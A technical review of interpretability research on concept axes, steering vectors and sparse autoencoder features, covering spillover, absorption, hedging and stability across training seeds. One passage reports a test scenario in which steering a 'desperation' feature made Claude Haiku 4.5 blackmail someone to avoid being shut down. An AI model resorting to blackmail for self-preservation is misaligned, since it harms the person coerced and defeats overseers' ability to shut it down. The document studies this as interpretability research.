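The spillover effects were much smaller in the 70B model, and so were the direct effects, which Kozlowski and Boutyline measured by steering a word along an axis and recording its rating on the same scale. The two models differed by a factor of about ten. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is more resilient to steering, not that its concepts are more independent. This fits the data, since independent concepts would reduce spillover but not the direct effects, though it doesn't explain why the large model is more resilient.

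One possible source is how Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the effect. An edit that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an answer raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 98% only to 98.7%. A model with more confident answers would therefore seem harder to steer. This happened with Qwen3 1.7B, where many pairs of axes seemed to have almost no spillover until they measured the effects in logits instead of probabilities. They may also have edited the 70B model too late, halfway through its layers compared with 30% of the way through the small model. By then, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the rated word to later tokens.

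The earlier experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues showed a similar difference, which late editing cannot explain because they edited token embeddings before the first layer of three Gemma 3 models. They moved a word's embedding along an axis by 0.35 times the embedding's length, then scaled the result back to the original length. They then had the model choose between antonyms from another scale, averaging over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options. In their example, moving "winter" towards beautiful made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. In the smallest model (1B), edits shifted ratings by about 10 percentage points on average for the most aligned pairs of axes. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B models, but they still rose clearly with the cosine between the axes.

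### Side effects on whole answers

Cosine is a much weaker predictor when the outcome is a whole answer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours, such as brevity, empathy and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each steering vector was the difference in means between prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it. They added a vector at every token and had another language model score the answers on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

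Ong and colleagues found a reliable side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. They then fitted a line relating side effects to cosines and tested it on behaviours they had left out. The cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma 3 4B, 1% for Gemma 3 12B and 19% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several variants, including whitened cosines, explained 23%. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so a low cosine with a safety-related direction does not guarantee that steering is safe.

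Cosine similarity is symmetric, but steering effects need not be. Among pairs of behaviours that reliably affected each other, 18% to 26% did so with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both signs correctly for those pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

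The word-rating experiments are an easier case for cosine. The model rates one word on one property, using the same kind of antonyms that define the axis. A behaviour such as thoroughness depends on a whole answer, and the direction that produces it may differ from the direction that indicates it. Ong and colleagues allowed for this difference in their own forecast of how steering with vector vᵢ changes behaviour j:

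predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here W is a linear map from the steered layer to a layer four or five layers later, and rⱼ is a probe, a direction that predicts the behaviour's score from activations at the later layer. Both were fitted to unsteered text. For new steering vectors, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts leave most of the variation unexplained, and the scores come from a language model whose ratings closely matched a human's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

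Steering vectors built from different prompts can point in similar directions and still have no effect on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models' written reasoning reflect more faithfully what influenced their answers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from different sets of prompts had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them did not change behaviour. The prompts may have revealed a consistent direction that does not influence the model's behaviour.

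### Steering with SAE features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early quantitative test of decoder directions, covered 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

Within that range, some features acted as their labels suggested. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's age-bias score by 13% and its gender-bias score by only 10%. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic notes that it chose the features by the contexts that activate them, which need not match their effects on the output. These results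 are evidence against relying on labels, but they don't show whether the geometry predicts off-target effects. Comparing those effects with the cosines between decoder directions would have tested that.

*Look Before You Steer* relates the geometry of decoder directions to steering. It takes features that are more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and, for each one, looks for the smallest multiple of its decoder direction that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with closer neighbours in the dictionary needed smaller multiples. The relation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the average cosine with the 50 nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of −0.55 with the size of the multiple across 73 features. It was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and not detectable at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B or among the responsive features of Qwen3-8B.

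Neighbours of the easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for neighbours of the others. The study's explanation is that steering a feature also activates its neighbours, which add to the effect if they also promote refusal. But steering adds a single vector to the model, and the model contains no SAE whose other features could activate. A simpler explanation is that features with refusal-related neighbours themselves point more towards refusal. If so, each feature's own cosine with the refusal direction should predict how strongly it must be steered at least as well as its neighbours' average cosine does. Testing this would require a refusal direction from another source, because the study computed its own by averaging the decoder directions of the features it was testing.

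Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, report that features aligned with a probe direction are better for steering. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared each feature's cosine similarity to the probe direction with its rank on scores such as the difference in its activity between positive and negative examples, and measured steering success only for large sets of features. When they replaced some of the features in each set with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones, average success rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. This modestly supports the idea that features with similar decoder directions have similar effects.

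### Features that read and directions that act

A feature can detect something reliably without influencing the related behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well it matches the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well it predicts the effect of steering. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model keep repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature that had an output score of 0.81 produced coherent text on that feature's subject.

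An informal case study posted on an online forum in 2026 found a similar split for personality. Its author fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on conversations in which the system prompt gave numerical scores for five personality traits. Some SAE features tracked the score for neuroticism with correlations of around 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality. The author then built a steering vector from prompts with anxious and calm language, which did change how neurotic the answers were, and compared it with the decoder directions:

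| Features | Average projection on the steering vector | Median rank | Number in the top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked the neuroticism score | 0.027 | 7,695 | 0 |
| Distinguished anxious from calm language | 0.158 | 70 | 11 |

The cosine was informative in this case, since the features that tracked the number were no more aligned with the steering vector than chance would predict, and they did not steer the model. The other group's high rank is less surprising, because the author chose those features with the same kind of contrast that produced the vector. A sum of the vector's 32 largest SAE components also changed the model's personality, so the aligned decoder directions had an effect together.

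The study interprets the first group as detecting the score in the prompt, which later features must translate into behaviour. But across 90 answers, the score had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the answer (−0.015). The fine-tuned model apparently did not follow the score in these answers, so no feature that tracked it could have been helping to translate it into behaviour. The split is also not universal, since for refusal, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those aligned with the steering vector.

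A direction built from labelled examples can also detect a concept without steering the model well. Liu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a linear probe, trained to tell positive from negative examples, and with the difference in means. On a task where the prompt conflicts with the model's own knowledge, the success rate was 41.1% without steering, 42.4% with the probe direction and 60.3% with the difference in means. In Llama 2 7B, however, the probe did slightly better than the difference in means on all three tasks.

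Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers who want to remove a bias should use encoder directions. They worked with image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and not with a language model's residual stream. They selected SAE features related to gender, trained a classifier to predict gender from them, and used the classifier's weights to combine the features' encoder directions into one axis. They then removed each embedding's component along this axis. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, they compared this with two alternatives:

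| Method | Gender imbalance in retrieved images (lower is better) | Classification score for the worst-off group (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Remove an axis of encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove an axis of decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Set the features to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |

Using encoder directions left about half as much imbalance as using decoder directions, but it lowered the classification score slightly more. A milder version of the encoder method kept the classification score almost unchanged (0.752) but left an imbalance of 0.079.

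The way Bărbălau and colleagues built the axis favours the encoder. Their classifier uses the features' values before the activation function, which are eᵢ · x plus a constant. With classifier weights wᵢ, its score therefore depends on

Σᵢ wᵢ (eᵢ · x) = (Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ) · x

The vector in brackets is exactly the axis they removed, so the classifier could no longer distinguish the embeddings. Combining decoder directions with the same weights does not guarantee this.

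Silencing a concept's detector can leave some of the concept's effect in the activation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, concept A has direction (1, 0), B has (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder direction for A is (0.8, −0.6). One unit of both concepts gives the activation (1.6, 0.8), and B alone gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component along A's decoder direction turns both into (0, 0.8), which erases A but also removes part of B. Removing the component along the encoder direction instead gives (0.96, 1.28) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 1.6 units and 1 unit of B. The detector for A now outputs zero in both cases, but A's presence still shows up as extra B, which another part of a model could use. Which direction to remove therefore depends on whether the goal is to block a known detector or to remove what a concept contributes.

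### Downstream connections

A feature affects the output through the components in later layers that read it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, used this to distinguish features that otherwise look alike. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a model related to the SAE, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes to several later ones.

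Two of these features were active on the word "green", and both raised the scores of green-related tokens. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green", while the second connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the model was asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

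Goel and colleagues measured these connections by how strongly one feature's output feeds another's input, weighted by how the two are active together on real text. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means that it always put the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

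| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.1, against 2.5 for guessing. With only ten groups, the average for random rankings would vary by about 0.12 if repeated rankings of a group agreed, so even the best result is not far outside what chance would produce. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They also chose the groups so that activating text and output tokens looked similar, which made those two kinds of information likely to do badly.

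They also applied the method to features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one candidate feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model resort to blackmail, and steering with the others did not.

These results suggest why a feature's cosine with a concept axis may predict little about its effects. A feature's top output tokens already reflect how its decoder direction aligns with the vocabulary, and they hardly separated the candidates. An axis averaged from words such as "green" and "red" could give both green features the same projection, since it contains no information about which later features respond to them. Geometry still matters in this account, because the connection between two features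 depends on how the direction one writes aligns with the direction the later one detects. Unlike the concept axis, that second direction is one the model uses, or at least the transcoder's estimate of one.

### Why alignment and effect come apart

For a small push, the effect of steering can be written in terms of one direction. Let y be a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds of the answer "warm", and let g be its gradient, the direction in activation space in which y rises fastest. Adding a small multiple α of a decoder direction d changes the score by approximately

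α (g · d)

A projection on a warmth axis u measures d · u instead. The two agree if g points along u but can otherwise differ greatly. If u has a cosine of 0.5 with g and 0.6 with d, the cosine between g and d can be anything from −0.39 to 0.99. The sign of the effect is certain only if the squares of the two known cosines add up to more than one. With cosines around 0.1, as in most rankings of SAE features, alignment can at best predict effects on average over many features.

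The gradient may have no component along the part of d that lies on the axis, in which case later layers do not use that part. The gradient also varies between inputs, which is why the second green feature affected the hexadecimal code but not the colour of grass. Later layers could also cancel the change by writing its opposite. Recording the projection on the axis at later layers would distinguish these cases, because the projection would return towards its original value if later layers cancelled the change, but would stay shifted if they did not use it.

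Ong and colleagues did something close to this check. They replaced the shift their linear map predicted with the actual change in activations after steering, which improved their forecasts slightly in some cases and not at all in others. So the linear map was not the main source of error over the four or five layers they covered, and the main source was probably the probes, which turn a shift into a predicted behaviour.

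Stronger steering has nonlinear effects. Ong and colleagues used only strengths that kept the text fluent, yet a straight line failed to fit in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although the curvature was small. At high strengths, normalisation also shrinks the original activation. If the added vector is three times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, everything the model had represented there shrinks to 1/√10, or about 32%, of its usual size. Anthropic suggests that its method may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, so a poor answer at extreme strengths may reflect this damage rather than the concept.

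### What steering shows about a feature

If steering with a decoder direction changes behaviour more than steering with random directions of the same length, the model can respond to that direction, but the feature may not play the same role on ordinary text. There, it may never be as strong as in the experiment, or it may be inactive when the behaviour occurs. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the size of their edits to keep the output coherent, not to match how much words normally differ along the axis. If the most beautiful and the ugliest word were only 0.1 of an activation's length apart on the axis, a push of 0.33 of that length would move every word outside the normal range.

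Strong steering can also make an unrelated feature seem relevant. The Qwen feature for code injection had a cosine of 0.077 with the shift caused by bad medical advice, so adding 13 units of its decoder direction adds one unit along the shift. That might worsen the model's medical advice even if code injection has nothing to do with it. Steering with the decoder direction minus its component along the shift would reveal this.

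Testing claims about what a feature ordinarily does requires edits within its normal range of activation, such as ablating it on text where it is active. Ablating a random sample of features with high, middling and low cosines with a concept axis would test whether the cosine predicts the effect. None of the steering experiments above did this.

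## Random dictionaries, planted features and retraining

A cosine between a decoder direction and a concept axis could result from how the language model arranges its concepts or from the SAE's training. Researchers can separate the two by training SAEs on artificial data with known directions, replacing the learned directions with random ones, and retraining an SAE to see which directions it learns again.

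### Recovering known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features and about 20 features active at a time. A perfect SAE would therefore have had one decoder direction for each true direction.

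The four types limit the number of active features in different ways. TopK keeps the largest feature strengths for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. A true direction counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.35.

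When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). In a more realistic version, where a few directions were common and most were rare, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Yet all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary contains the right directions.

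In one respect, this test is harder than a real model would be, because the active directions interfere with each other more. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 20 are active at strength 1, the reading of each one includes noise of about √19 × 0.1 = 0.44 from the other 19. With 160 random directions active at the same strength in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the noise would be about 0.26.

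Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations between real features to make recovery harder. They also tried a benchmark with correlated features and measured the average cosine between a true direction and its closest decoder direction. With 20 active features, the average was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other SAE types.

Even a recovered feature can have the wrong projection. Suppose the true direction f has a cosine of 0.3 with a concept axis u, and the SAE's direction d has a cosine of 0.8 with f. Then

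d · u = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 (e · u)

where e is a vector of length one, at right angles to f, that represents the SAE's error. If the error has nothing to do with the axis, the projection is 0.24. If e · u is 0.5, the projection is 0.54, almost twice the true value.

### SAEs with random decoders

The true directions of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could not learn freely. Their main experiments used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and three restricted versions:

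- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random initial values, and training changes only the rest of the SAE. The initial values came from a random distribution with the same covariance as real activations.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random initial value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

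They tested how well a single feature could classify text, for example by language or by a person's profession (sparse probing). They also tested causal editing, in which they replaced some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan while keeping its other facts about the city. With BatchTopK and 160 active features, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
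|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, language models labelled 200 features and used the labels to predict which passages would activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen decoder (87% in the paper's abstract). With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

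The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it uses different baselines for different tests. The soft-frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on interpretability and editing, and the fully frozen decoder came close on probing, but neither came close on every test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the other comparisons do not show that the versions are equally good.

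The interpretability result still matters for concept axes because a feature's label depends on the encoder. If the encoder can learn a clear pattern while the decoder direction stays close to its random starting point, a good label does not show that the direction's angles are meaningful.

However, a soft-frozen decoder can still learn some structure. A cosine of at least 0.8 with the initial direction leaves a learned part of length up to 0.6. If the initial direction is at right angles to a warmth axis and the learned part lies along that axis, the feature's cosine with warmth can reach 0.6. The top features in the rankings of misaligned personas reached only about 0.14. Two related features could also share their learned part, which would give them a cosine of up to 0.6² = 0.36. A soft-frozen dictionary could therefore have clusters and aligned features as clear as those in many trained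 ones. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true direction, but rankings along concept axes rely on much smaller cosines.

They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, and the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Even this limit allows a learned part of length up to 0.31.

Only the fully frozen decoder has no learned arrangement, so it would be a useful control for a ranking, though Korznikov and colleagues did not measure angles in it. The labels in such a ranking might not look random. Suppose one frozen direction happens to have a cosine of 0.08 with warmth. Activating that feature on warm text slightly reduces the reconstruction error, so the encoder may learn to activate it there. The top of the ranking could then have labels about warmth even though no decoder direction had moved. In that case,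 sensible labels at the top of an ordinary ranking would be weak evidence that training had arranged the directions by meaning. Cosines well above those in the frozen dictionary would be better evidence.

### Planted motion directions

In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) planted known directions in artificial activations to check a method for testing whether a video model's features respond to an object's motion and not just to its position. The activations had 768 dimensions, with 5 directions for aspects of motion such as speed and acceleration, 100 for fixed properties and 50 for position. They trained an SAE on these activations, and the test flagged 8 of its 6,144 features.

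Each flagged feature had a best cosine of between 0.57 and 0.76 with a planted motion direction, while chance would produce a maximum of about 0.15 in a search of this size. On average, 58% of a flagged feature's squared length lay in the space spanned by the motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the other features. The SAE had clearly learned something about the planted directions. But none of the eight flagged features would count as recovered at a threshold of 0.8, and the vectors appear to be encoder directions, so the result is weak evidence about the decoder.

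The test can detect very weak alignment. The researchers applied it to directions they chose without using an SAE, and it flagged all 20 directions whose cosine with the motion space was 0.008. A feature's response to motion can therefore be highly statistically significant even when almost all of its direction represents something else.

### Absorption

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. Suppose every passage about scarves is also about warmth, and the model represents scarves and warmth by perpendicular unit vectors s and w. A passage about scarves then has the activation s + w. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept needs two active features with a total strength of 2. If the scarf feature instead has the direction (s + w)/√2, it can reconstruct the same activation alone with a strength of 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

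The scarf feature's cosine with warmth has risen from 0 to 0.71, although the model's own directions have not changed. The warmth feature keeps the direction w but stays inactive on scarves.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced this effect in a toy model with four features whose directions were at right angles. The SAE recovered all four directions when the features occurred independently, but when the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's direction for the second became a combination of both. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

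One example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. A feature appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe direction for "starts with S". That was about a fifth of the first feature's cosine, but the "short" feature's activation was about five times the first feature's usual activation, so it contributed about as much along the probe direction as the first feature normally would.

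Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the feature's component along the probe direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. This is good causal evidence about a projection because it separates the part of a decoder direction that lies along an axis from the rest. It also shows that the part along the axis can account for a feature's whole effect on a behaviour, even at a cosine of 0.12, if the feature is strong enough.

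The cosine was far below the 0.71 in the scarf example because the rest of the direction was about eight times as long as the part along the probe. The "short" feature would therefore rank far below the main one for "starts with S".

An absorbed concept can be true of the feature that absorbs it, since "short" does start with S. But which features absorb a general concept can seem arbitrary. A scarf feature could rank above a mitten feature on warmth only because the SAE absorbed warmth into the scarf feature and not the mitten feature.

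### Hedging

Korznikov and colleagues mention another known fault, feature hedging, in which a feature mixes in parts of correlated concepts. It can occur when the dictionary is too small to give each concept its own feature. Suppose an SAE has a feature for scarves but none for warmth, and some passages about scarves have nothing to do with warmth. Let the scarf feature have the same strength whenever a passage mentions scarves. The decoder's offset can supply the average amount of warmth in passages without scarves. The error is then smallest if the scarf feature's decoder direction is proportional to

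s + (p₁ − p₀) w

where p₁ is the share of scarf passages that involve warmth, and p₀ is the share of other passages that do.

| Warmth in scarf passages | Warmth in other passages | Cosine of the scarf feature with warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 0% | 20% | −0.20 |

So the feature's projection on warmth measures how often scarves and warmth occur together, even though the model stores them in directions at right angles. In the first row, the feature also adds some warmth to the reconstruction of scarf passages that contain none.

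A larger dictionary could remove the hedging by giving warmth its own feature, but it would also have room for more specific features that could absorb warmth.

### Retraining with another seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. It paired their features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a block of Pythia-160M. Across nine seeds for the Pythia block, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

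Some features without a counterpart had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10.

Agreement between runs was higher in the residual stream of GPT-2 than in Llama. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a counterpart in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a counterpart, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. The smaller model and dictionary may explain much of the difference.

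Features that rarely reappeared after retraining were active less often than stable features, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their labels mentioned parts of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings. This is encouraging for concepts such as warmth, which are closer to these than to parts of words.

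These results also bear on whether trained decoder directions are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 5% of training, an SAE's reconstruction was already nearly as good as it would get, while most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. They suggest that SAEs may succeed mainly through small adjustments to random directions. But two runs start from unrelated directions. If a feature in each run keeps a cosine of c with its starting point, and the rest of both directions is the same, the cosine between them is about 1 − c². With c = 0.8, this is 0.36, far below the 0.7 threshold for a match. Features that match across runs must usually have moved until c was about 0.55 or less. At least half of the directions in the GPT-2 SAEs therefore cannot be slightly adjusted random vectors.

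The agreement across seeds also did not come only from the SAE training procedure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had labels that scored well. Agreement across seeds therefore distinguishes the trained model from the random one better than label scores do.

Comparisons between SAEs are only informative if their initial weights differ. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Google's interpretability team used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Some of the similarity between dictionaries for different layers may therefore come from their shared starting directions.

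The share of stable features also varies in image models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings and found that 50, 211 and 368 of them carried over to all four other seeds.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had a cosine below 0.7 with every feature in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match had a cosine of about 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed.

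Other features in the larger SAEs combined several features from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. If the directions for colours and shapes are at right angles, then for the same model, a ranking along "blue" has one feature with a cosine of 1 in the small dictionary and three with a cosine of 0.71 in the large one, for blue squares, circles and triangles.

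To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, used about four of them for each decoder direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 6% of the squared length of a random vector in this space. Some of the difference could come from the uneven overall shape of the dictionary, but the parts it found were also interpretable. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature's own label out of five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

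The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities, presumably because technology companies are based there. It could therefore have a positive projection on a California axis even though Android is not a place.

### Newer training methods

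Newer types of SAE reconstruct activations better, but their features do not always recur more often. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the most stable features in the older design that penalises feature strengths:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a strength penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
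| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work with different numbers of active features. Its reconstruction was slightly worse than TopK's, but its features were much more stable. Longer training helped, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

TopK was the least stable SAE type here, but it recovered more of the true directions than any other type in the tests on artificial data. A stable SAE isn't necessarily accurate, because it could learn the same wrong direction every time it is trained.

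Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable features. The method requires training several SAEs first, but a ranking of the resulting features is less likely to depend on one seed.

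The signed SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues address the separate problem of wasted features. With half as many features as a standard gated SAE, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well or better at all six sites tested and had far fewer dead features. The comparisons measured only reconstruction and feature use, so they do not show that the signed directions are closer to the model's own.

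### Stable axes and unstable features

A concept axis built from words or prompts does not depend on an SAE, so retraining the SAE can change only where the features lie along the axis. An axis taken from a single decoder direction is less stable, because another training run may not learn that feature.

Features that don't recur across training runs can still describe the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one run spanned a subspace that also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but features for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide up a plane in many ways. But in GPT-2, the shared subspace had an effective dimension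 about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding it again is much weaker evidence than finding the same features.

A plane with three features shows what could survive retraining. Suppose one run learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°, and the warmth axis lies at 0°:

| Run | Projections on warmth | Sum of squared projections |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 |
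| Second | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 1.5 |

No feature in one run has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, and the highest projection falls from 1 to 0.5. But the total squared length along the axis is the same in both dictionaries. Retraining could therefore change which feature is the warmest without changing whether the dictionary represents warmth.

Features that match across runs can also change position on an axis. If a feature in one run has a projection of 0.3 on the axis, a matching feature in another run that has a cosine of 0.7 with the first can have any projection from −0.47 to 0.89. If the difference between the two features is unrelated to the axis, the second projection will be about 0.21.

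Gerasimov and colleagues did not project their features onto concept axes, so it is still unclear how much feature rankings change between training runs. To measure this, researchers could rank the features of several independently trained SAEs along the same axis and correlate the projections of matched features. They should also vary the dictionary size, because SAEs of the same size trained on the same text may all show the same absorption and hedging.
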